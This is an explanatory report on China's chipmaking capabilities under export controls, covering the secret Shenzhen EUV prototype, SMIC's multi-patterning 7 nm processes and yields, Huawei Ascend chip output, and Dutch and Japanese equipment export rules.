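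China's most secret lithography project is an EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Most of what is known about it comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025), which relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. They said that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines.

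The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. The team tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machines, so it built one many times larger to get more power. By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Producing EUV light is an early step in building an EUV machine. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and customers began selling chips made with its EUV machines only in 2019. EUV optics also absorb most of the light. Even a very good mirror absorbs about 30% of it, so after ten mirrors less than 3% would be left. A team with poorer mirrors needs a stronger light source to expose wafers at the same speed.

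The Shenzhen team is weak in both. Reuters' sources said it lagged behind ASML largely because it could not get optics like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun found a way to feed the light into the optical system, which made the prototype operational, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

Two other Chinese groups have published results on EUV light sources. Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, leads a group in Shanghai whose source converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. At 100 watts, each exposure would take about six times as long with the same optics.

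No report since December 2025 has shown the prototype printing a chip, and TrendForce wrote in September 2026 that it still had not printed one. The lack of news is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the project is secret and a first success might be kept secret for a while.

#### What former ASML staff contributed

Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from the company, so they knew the technology but no longer had a career there to protect. One Chinese engineer who joined from ASML received a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using aliases. China began a wider campaign to hire chip experts from abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) and help buying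 a home.

ASML can do little to stop this. It limits how many employees can see EUV information, and its staff promise to keep its secrets even after they leave. But European privacy law restricts how closely ASML can track former employees, and courts outside China can't easily enforce the promise there. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had sued anyone in the Shenzhen project.

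Unlike the process engineers that SMIC hired, these recruits did not join a company with working machines. A former ASML engineer may know how the parts of an EUV machine fit together and which designs failed, but can't make a Zeiss mirror with that knowledge alone, so the project has also had to find parts. It has taken components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It has also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

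To spread expertise beyond the veterans, the project also has about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and those who successfully reassemble a component get a bonus. This teaches them how the parts fit together, but not necessarily how to make new ones to the same precision, which may be why the optics remain the weak point.

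### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

Forecasts vary partly because they cover different milestones. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese machines would be making advanced chips on a large commercial scale. UBS analysts, whose views TrendForce reported in September, estimated when China could build immersion machines in volume.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
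| Official or company plans | About 20 machines in 2027 | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | – | Working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2–5 years | Unlikely within 10 years |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production, 2032–38 | Large-scale 5 nm production, 2037–44 |

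The AI Futures Project based its dates on how quickly ASML advanced. It judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML launched a machine capable of 7 nm eight years later, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm three years after that. Adding 8–11 years to 2025 gives 2033–36. A second calculation, comparing the histories of the whole industries, widens the range to 2032–38.

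This forecast already took account of SMIC's tests and Yuliangsheng's plan to start mass production in 2027, so the July news doesn't overturn it. But the method depends on the history of one company, ASML, and China could be faster than ASML was. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip ASML's early attempt to make EUV light from xenon and start with tin. It also has better AI than ASML had, which could write control software and reduce the number of physical experiments. The AI Futures Project considers the size of AI's effect one of the largest uncertainties, and ASML's history can't be used to estimate it.

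Other differences could make China slower. ASML's suppliers were already world leaders when EUV development began, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist for the two main kinds of DUV light, so a Chinese machine might still need Japanese photoresist. @lithos_graphein thinks even the 2030 estimates for immersion machines are wrong, because fabs that can still buy from ASML have no reason to help a local rival improve.

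### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Critics of the controls, including Hindustan Times, expect a wider ban to speed up work on Chinese alternatives. The Select Committee answers that limits on sales will not change goals Beijing set before the controls. It adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use.

The dates support the Select Committee's view of the Chinese government's intentions. SMEE received its DUV assignment in 2002, and the 2015 roadmap set targets for immersion and EUV machines. The first two rounds of the Big Fund, in 2014 and 2019, totaled about $52 billion.

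But government targets didn't give fabs a reason to buy worse machines. SMEE had state support for two decades and still found few customers for its more advanced machines, because Chinese fabs could buy better ones abroad. Export controls gave some of those fabs a reason to work with local suppliers. YMTC, for example, changed its suppliers after the United States restricted it. Huawei turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and SiCarrier appeared the following year.

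The market share figures can't show how much of the growth the controls caused. Local suppliers gained most after the controls tightened, but in the same years China built many fabs for older chips, which Chinese machines suit best, and the government pressed fabs to buy locally. Lithography is under some of the strictest controls and has the lowest local share among the machine types with available figures. This suggests that pressure to replace foreign machines achieves little when they are too hard to copy. However, Chinese fabs could still buy the NXT:1980i, so they were under less pressure than the EUV ban might imply.

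The controls could still be worthwhile even if they sped up substitution. Suppose a complete ban on foreign immersion machines brought forward a good Chinese one from 2036 to 2032. Chinese fabs would have fewer new machines until 2032 but would stop depending on foreign suppliers four years sooner. People who think the next few years of AI development will be decisive may accept that trade-off. @lithos_graphein would not, arguing that China's chips will become obsolete if it stays dependent on older ASML machines, and that ending ASML's servicing would hand those machines and their data to Aishengna. China's large stock of immersion machines also limits what a ban on new sales could achieve before 2032.

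In etching, deposition and cleaning, banning a foreign machine when a Chinese one is already nearly as good mostly transfers sales to Naura or AMEC and gives them more data from working fabs. A ban would hold China back more if it covered only the machines and machine parts that Chinese companies still can't make.

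## What Chinese foundries can make with the tools and people they have

Until Chinese lithography machines are ready for production, SMIC and Hua Hong must make their most advanced chips with imported immersion DUV machines. These machines cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so engineers form the lines in several stages. SMIC has sold 7 nm chips made this way since about 2021. The method uses more machine time per chip than EUV would, which limits how many chips SMIC can make.

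### Printing lines finer than the machine can resolve

Engineers describe a row of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. If the lines and gaps are equally wide, each measures half a pitch. A standard formula gives the smallest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the mask and the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1 with better techniques, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

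Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With a demanding but workable k1 of 0.28, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, which gives a pitch of about 80 nm. Even at the physical limit, the pitch would be about 71 nm. With the same k1, ASML's most advanced EUV machines could print a half-pitch of about 7 nm, because their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm.

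A 7 nm chip needs a wire pitch much finer than 80 nm in its lowest layers. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, and measured a wire pitch of 32.5 nm (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026).

Fabs can use self-aligned double patterning to make lines closer together than their lithography machines can print in one exposure. The lithography machine first prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, measured from the center of one line to the center of the next. A deposition machine covers their tops and sides with a thin film, and an etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides. The fab then removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain for each line, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. These walls serve as the stencil for etching the chip itself. In quadruple patterning, the fab first repeats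 the process using the walls as the temporary lines, which can bring the pitch down to 20 nm.

Ahmad and Wagner's measurements show where SMIC probably used each method.

| Part of the Kirin 9030 | Pitch | Likely method | Pitch the machine had to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 128 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | 130 nm |
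| Second wiring layer | 38 nm | Double patterning | 76 nm |
| Third wiring layer | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 80–82 nm |

Double patterning would not have been enough for the lowest wiring layer. The machine would have had to print lines 65 nm apart, which is below the 71 nm limit.

Quadruple patterning needs one exposure, not four, to create all the lines. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. For less regular patterns, a fab can instead divide the lines between two or more masks and print each set in turn.

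### What the extra steps cost

Every extra exposure takes time on a lithography machine. If a machine can expose 300 wafers an hour, it can finish a layer that needs three exposures on only 100 wafers an hour, so the fab needs three times as many lithography machines for that layer as it would with a single exposure. It also needs more deposition and etching machines. This is one reason Chinese fabs want so many immersion machines, and why a shortage of other equipment can hold back their 7 nm production.

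The extra steps also create more chances for error. If every temporary line comes out 2 nm too wide, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between 2 nm too wide and 2 nm too narrow. In the Kirin 9030's lowest wiring layer, line widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as a sign of quadruple patterning. Uneven lines can make parts of a chip slower, and lines too close together can short-circuit.

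Such faults reduce the yield. As an illustration, suppose a wafer holds 80 chips and costs $10,000 to process.

| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip | Wafers needed for 64,000 good chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | $312.50 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 64 | $156.25 | 1,000 |

A foundry with half the yield of a competitor spends twice as much money and machine time on each good chip. A government can cover the extra cost with subsidies, but extra machine time is harder to get when foreign governments restrict the machines.

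Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. In the simplest model, defects fall randomly on the wafer and a single defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

The research group Epoch AI uses this model to compare phone and AI chips. If 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work, only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies would work at the same defect density. Actual yields can be higher, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest as a slower chip.

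The effect of die size on yield probably influenced the design of Huawei's Ascend processors for AI data centres. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, combines two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, from 2026, has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer.

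### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC's first 7 nm process, called N+1, became public in 2022, when analysts identified it in a cryptocurrency-mining chip. Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node* dates its arrival on the market to 2021, while The Standard's *News of SMIC's bid to double 7 nm chip production* gives 2022. A mining chip repeats one simple circuit many times, so it was weak evidence that SMIC could make a complex processor.

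The Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei released in August 2023, was much stronger evidence. Since losing access to TSMC, Huawei had relied on Qualcomm processors that American rules limited to 4G. The Mate 60 Pro instead used Huawei's own Kirin 9000S, the first known chip made with SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2. Like the process used for the 2022 chip, N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

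Huawei used N+2 for two more generations of phone processors, then moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 was denser than N+2 but much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, slightly more than the 107.7 million of N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its newest AI chips, has about 224 million.

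SMIC matched TSMC's N6 without EUV partly through design changes that shrank the basic circuits. It placed electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than to one side as in N6, and packed the second wiring layer much more tightly. These differences suggest that SMIC's engineers did more than copy TSMC. They may have learned from other companies, since Intel had used a similar wiring grid for its 10 nm chips, but they still had to make the combination work on their own machines. Hiring experienced engineers and training younger ones seems to have given SMIC skills that go beyond the processes the recruits already knew.

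The Kirin 9030 lags behind leading processors despite its high density. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Pro version performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's circuit designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing, and part comes from the newer TSMC processes Apple uses.

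SMIC can probably make one more substantial improvement with immersion machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's first 5 nm process. SMIC would need quadruple patterning in more wiring layers, so they expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did and to leave less room for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay in the 5–7 nm range until at least 2030, with about half the density of TSMC's best process throughout.

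Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and reports that the first one packs 54% more transistors into the same footprint. Epoch AI doesn't expect the technique in Ascend chips until 2030. A two-die stack works only if both dies do, so if each die has a 70% chance of working, the stack has a 49% chance, before counting bonding failures. Large AI dies would do much worse, and they also produce more heat.

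### Hua Hong as a second source

Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali may soon join SMIC in making 7 nm chips. It began developing its own 7 nm process in 2025, with help from Huawei and from Chinese toolmakers including SiCarrier, according to Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*. Huali wanted capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that had lost access to TSMC, was already using the line to prepare a prototype.

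SMIC seems to have supplied Huali with much of the knowledge. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali because the government told it to. If so, the Chinese state can make one company share its experience with a competitor, which would be unusual elsewhere. Huali would still have to tune the recipes to its own machines.

Money is less of an obstacle. Hua Hong's listed company planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan for the foundry's technology and research, and in September 2026 it completed the purchase of 97.5% of Huali (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). The American letters of April 2026 may have delayed the equipment. In any case, a few thousand wafers a month would be small next to SMIC's advanced capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts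 that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and forecasts 60,000 in 2026.

### How many of SMIC's chips work

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Outside estimates for AI chips are mostly low:

- About 20% for the AI chips of the designer Cambricon, in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.
- About 30% in 2025, from the bank Mizuho, according to Wccftech's *Mizuho*.
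- 30% by the end of 2025, from Morgan Stanley, as seen in a snippet on social media that Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes.

A 30% yield on the 910C's large dies implies, in the simple model, that about 78% of dies as small as the Kirin 9030's would work. That would explain how SMIC can supply chips for a popular phone and still struggle with AI chips, and why it had given AI chips only a small part of its advanced capacity, as Patel and colleagues reported in 2025. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (February 2026) reported that low 7 nm yields were still thought to be reducing SMIC's profit margins.

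A foundry with a poor yield can still make many chips if it processes enough wafers. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025. Each wafer has room for roughly 80 dies the size of the 910C's. At a 30% yield, a year of production at that volume would give about 2 million good dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs at two dies each.

### Ascend chips and the dies TSMC made

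Many of Huawei's AI chips contain dies from TSMC rather than SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. TSMC made them in 2023 and 2024, years after it stopped supplying Huawei openly. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

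These dies make it hard to judge SMIC by the number of Ascend chips Huawei sells. Estimates of that number for 2025 also differ by a factor of four. McGuire collected the lowest estimates in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, and the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives the highest, from the Chinese news site Guancha.

| Who made the estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | Source |
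|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (June 2025) | 200,000 | McGuire |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | McGuire |
| Mizuho | Over 700,000 | Wccftech |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| Guancha | 812,000 | Tom's Hardware |

The Commerce Department forecast how many AI chips China would make, so its figure may have left out chips with TSMC dies. The higher estimates are close to one another, but they may share some sources.

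TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so these chips needed about 2.2 million dies at most. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 2.8 million dies, slightly fewer than it got from TSMC.

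McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues disagree, and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. They thought many of these dies would go unused because Huawei lacked memory. Sales figures can't settle the disagreement, since they would look the same whether SMIC made few dies or many.

The 2026 chips are a better test of what SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC. In September 2026, Huawei said large systems built from Ascend 950s had entered large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If that is true, SMIC can make AI dies in volume, at least at the smaller size.

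#### Memory as the tighter limit

In 2026 China has a greater shortage of high-bandwidth memory than of logic dies. Chinese companies also stocked up on this memory before the US limits of December 2024 took full effect. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before, according to Patel and colleagues. In all, China acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

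Patel and colleagues expected the stock of foreign memory to run out and predicted that, without more, Huawei would make only about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million, which matches Huawei's own expected shipments as reported by the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory.

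| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

By these estimates, a third of the chips still depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

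### The effect on Chinese AI

Researchers compare chips of different power by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the most favourable end of the range. McGuire reached a similar figure of 4% by assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips, and considered that assumption generous.

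The conversion counts only theoretical arithmetic performance. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users' questions. It can also link thousands of chips into one system to make up for weaker individual ones. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so customers probably get less of the theoretical performance.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The site is one of China's largest, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

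The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller. On benchmark tests, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

This does not show that SMIC's chips can support a leading AI industry, because Chinese labs have not relied on them alone. Tom's Hardware reports that 2.2 million Nvidia chips reached China in 2025, compared with Huawei's 812,000. American rules also let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips through cloud services. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not finish, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that labs will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years.

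A lab with fewer chips can still train one very good model by concentrating them on it, but will find it harder to run many experiments at once or to serve hundreds of millions of users. Benchmark scores don't measure either of those abilities, so the small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show that computing power is unimportant.

Chinese labs may soon depend more on domestic production. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply almost 90% of the country's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45% in 2025, because China is promoting its own chips and few American ones are arriving through official channels. If smuggling and rented computing capacity don't make up for the chip shortage, it should affect Chinese models more clearly from 2027 onwards than it has so far.

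The controls on chipmaking machines may explain only part of the shortage. Patel and colleagues, who favour strict controls, calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough memory for all the logic dies. If that is right, restrictions on memory limited Huawei more in 2026 than restrictions on lithography did. But the machine controls also slow China's efforts to make its own high-bandwidth memory, and they keep SMIC on a process that limits what each chip can do.

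Lithography is likely to matter more as Chinese memory improves. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over it in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold, partly because TSMC will keep packing transistors more densely.

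Huawei could do somewhat better than this forecast. It said in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960, was three quarters ahead of schedule and would be ready in early 2027. An earlier launch would narrow the gap for a while, but SMIC would still have to use the same manufacturing process.

### The effect on the military

China does not publish which chips its weapons contain, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the controls have delayed any of them. Evidence from other countries suggests most weapons don't need advanced chips. Investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine found mainly ordinary commercial chips, many of them years old.

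A missile or aircraft may stay in service for decades, and its makers avoid replacing a chip they have already tested against heat, vibration and radiation. A guidance computer does far less calculation than an AI data centre. Radars need chips that handle high power and high frequencies, and a smaller node often doesn't help with that. The people charged in Taiwan in October 2026 had allegedly sought American radar and electronic warfare chips for China, which suggests that Chinese buyers still want some specialised foreign parts.

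SMIC and Hua Hong can make older kinds of logic chip in large numbers, using machines that the rules mostly let them buy. If existing Chinese weapons run on these older chips, the controls can do little to weaken those weapons. But the US government's main stated concern is military uses of advanced computing, such as weapons simulation.

The controls probably restrict military projects less than commercial AI. They mostly reduce the number of advanced chips, and an important military project can need relatively few. A supercomputer with 10,000 Ascend chips would use less than 1% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and the Chinese government could give such an order priority. An autonomous drone needs only a small, efficient chip, and SMIC already makes phone processors that could do some of the same work.

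The limits on commercial AI could still affect the military indirectly. The companies that supply China's armed forces with AI need many chips to develop models and serve customers. If a shortage leaves them with weaker models, the military may get weaker ones too. That effect has so far been small because Chinese models are only months behind US ones.

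## How Japan and the Netherlands control their own equipment

SMIC prints its 7 nm chips with Dutch immersion machines, and Chinese fabs also buy many of their etching, deposition and coating machines from Japan. US controls exempt most machines shipped from these two countries, so Dutch and Japanese law largely determines which ones China can still get. After issuing its October 2022 rules, Washington called on both governments to take similar steps, according to Arab News Japan (2023). Both now restrict many of the same machines as the United States, but they put fewer limits on who can buy other equipment and who can repair the machines already in China.

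### Dutch controls since 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China, reportedly to SMIC. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch government let the licence expire in 2019. It needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the European Union's control list. ASML could still export and service the less advanced DUV machines without a licence, according to the Dutch technology site Computable.

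*Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order in the government gazette, Staatscourant, has required exporters since 1 September 2023 to have a licence to send listed machines from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. The order distinguishes the more advanced immersion machines by their resolution and overlay error. Resolution is the smallest half-pitch given by the standard formula, with k1 set at its physical limit of 0.25.

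The Dutch rule covers machines that can print features of 45 nm or less. The best immersion machines can print features of about 36 nm, while a dry machine that uses the same 193 nm light with a numerical aperture of 0.93 reaches only about 52 nm, so it needs no licence. The rule separates newer immersion machines from older ones by overlay, the error in aligning one pattern with another. The order set the limit at 1.50 nm, measured when the same machine prints both patterns. ASML confirmed that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later models, according to van Gerven in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

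The order also covered some machines that deposit thin films, so it affected ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, as well as ASML. It included specially designed parts, software and technology for each listed machine. An exporter must name the final destination and the company that will use the machine. The minister can later withdraw a licence for reasons of national foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

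Around the end of 2023 the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that the United States had pressed for the change days before ASML was due to stop the shipments anyway. It identified the machines affected as two versions of the NXT:1980i, but those did not yet need a Dutch licence.

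The lack of new licences mattered more. In January 2024 ASML told investors that it did not expect to get any licences that year to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China. It warned that the restrictions would cost it 10–15% of its equipment sales in China, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. Case-by-case review has worked much like a ban on these machines.

#### The NXT:1980i

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its 2023 order to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), took effect the day after publication, so Chinese fabs had almost no time to order ahead. The 2023 order had given two months' notice. Immersion machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm still need no Dutch licence.

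ASML said the expanded Dutch export restrictions applied to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*. The company had previously needed US licences to export these machines because American but not Dutch rules covered them. The American rule does not apply when the exporting country controls such equipment itself, so Dutch officials took over the licensing decisions. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

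In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government stressed that it would assess each application separately and that the measure was not an export ban. CTS's import estimate of 89 NXT:1980i machines for 2025 supports this. If the estimate is roughly right, the government approved dozens of sales in the first full year of licensing.

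#### The additions of 2025

From 1 April 2025 the Dutch government also controlled equipment that fabs use before and after lithography. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) lists inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller, tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and more kinds of deposition and cleaning machines. The trade ministry described these as a very limited number of technologies, according to Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025).

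The same order requires a licence for any equipment that lets a listed lithography machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour. Chinese-owned fabs have imported about 300 immersion machines of the listed kinds, according to CTS. An upgrade that made all of them 10% faster would add as much capacity as 30 new machines. The order also covers software that uses computer models of the lithography process to improve the patterns on DUV masks.

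In November 2025 the EU added the most accurate group of immersion machines, those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, to its own export control list, so all member states must now require licences to export them. The group that includes the NXT:1980i stayed under the Dutch order, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). That order applies only to exports from the Netherlands, and moving a machine within the EU does not count as an export. If a fab elsewhere in the EU sold a used NXT:1980i to China, that country's rules would apply.

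### Japan's controls

Japan's trade ministry, METI, published its rules in May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 23 controlled items: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list covered more stages of chipmaking than the first Dutch order because Japanese companies make a wider range of machines. Japan also controls software designed for the listed machines, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023).

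Japan's rules apply to every destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They do not name China, but the procedure for selling there is stricter. A sale to China needs METI's individual approval, while exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). A company with good internal controls can also apply for a bulk licence instead of applying for each transaction, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

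In 2024 Japan extended its controls to certain electron microscopes used to examine chips and to technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design that the leading foundries use at their newest nodes.

Japan uses its End User List to warn exporters about foreign organisations that may be helping to develop weapons, a narrower purpose than that of the American Entity List. METI says the list is not an embargo. For example, a Japanese company that wants to sell a vacuum pump that is not on the control list to a Chinese institute on the End User List must apply for a licence, unless the pump will clearly not help to develop weapons.

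Japan's End User List had 748 names from February 2025, according to METI's *Review of the End User List*. METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) raised the number to 835, in 15 countries and regions, from 9 October, and added concerns about conventional weapons to the existing ones about missiles and weapons of mass destruction. A commercial fab does not meet these criteria just because it makes advanced chips, so Japan may have no reason to list a company that the United States restricts for that alone.

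### How the three countries' rules compare

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Listed advanced machines, and almost any item under the regulations for a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips | EUV and the more accurate immersion machines; some deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | 23 items for six stages of chipmaking, plus later additions |
| Countries | Mainly China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler procedures for 42 countries and regions |
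| Named companies | Entity List | No equivalent list; officials review the buyer in each application | End User List, for links to weapons |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | American companies need a licence, which BIS will usually refuse | Allowed, but special parts, software and technology for listed machines need a licence | Allowed, but software for listed machines needs a licence |
| People | Americans need a licence for some work, with exemptions | No limit on taking a job; limits on transferring listed technology | No limit on taking a job; limits on transferring listed technology |

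The United States can restrict an ordinary machine because of what the buyer's fab produces, but the Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking equipment depend mainly on the machine's technical features. An etching machine that falls just short of a Japanese threshold can therefore go to a fab making 7 nm chips, unless METI has concerns about weapons.

American toolmakers need a licence to service advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can do so without one, even for machines they may no longer sell there. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, calls this a major gap. Servicing matters a great deal to SMIC, which has already bought most of the lithography machines it uses.

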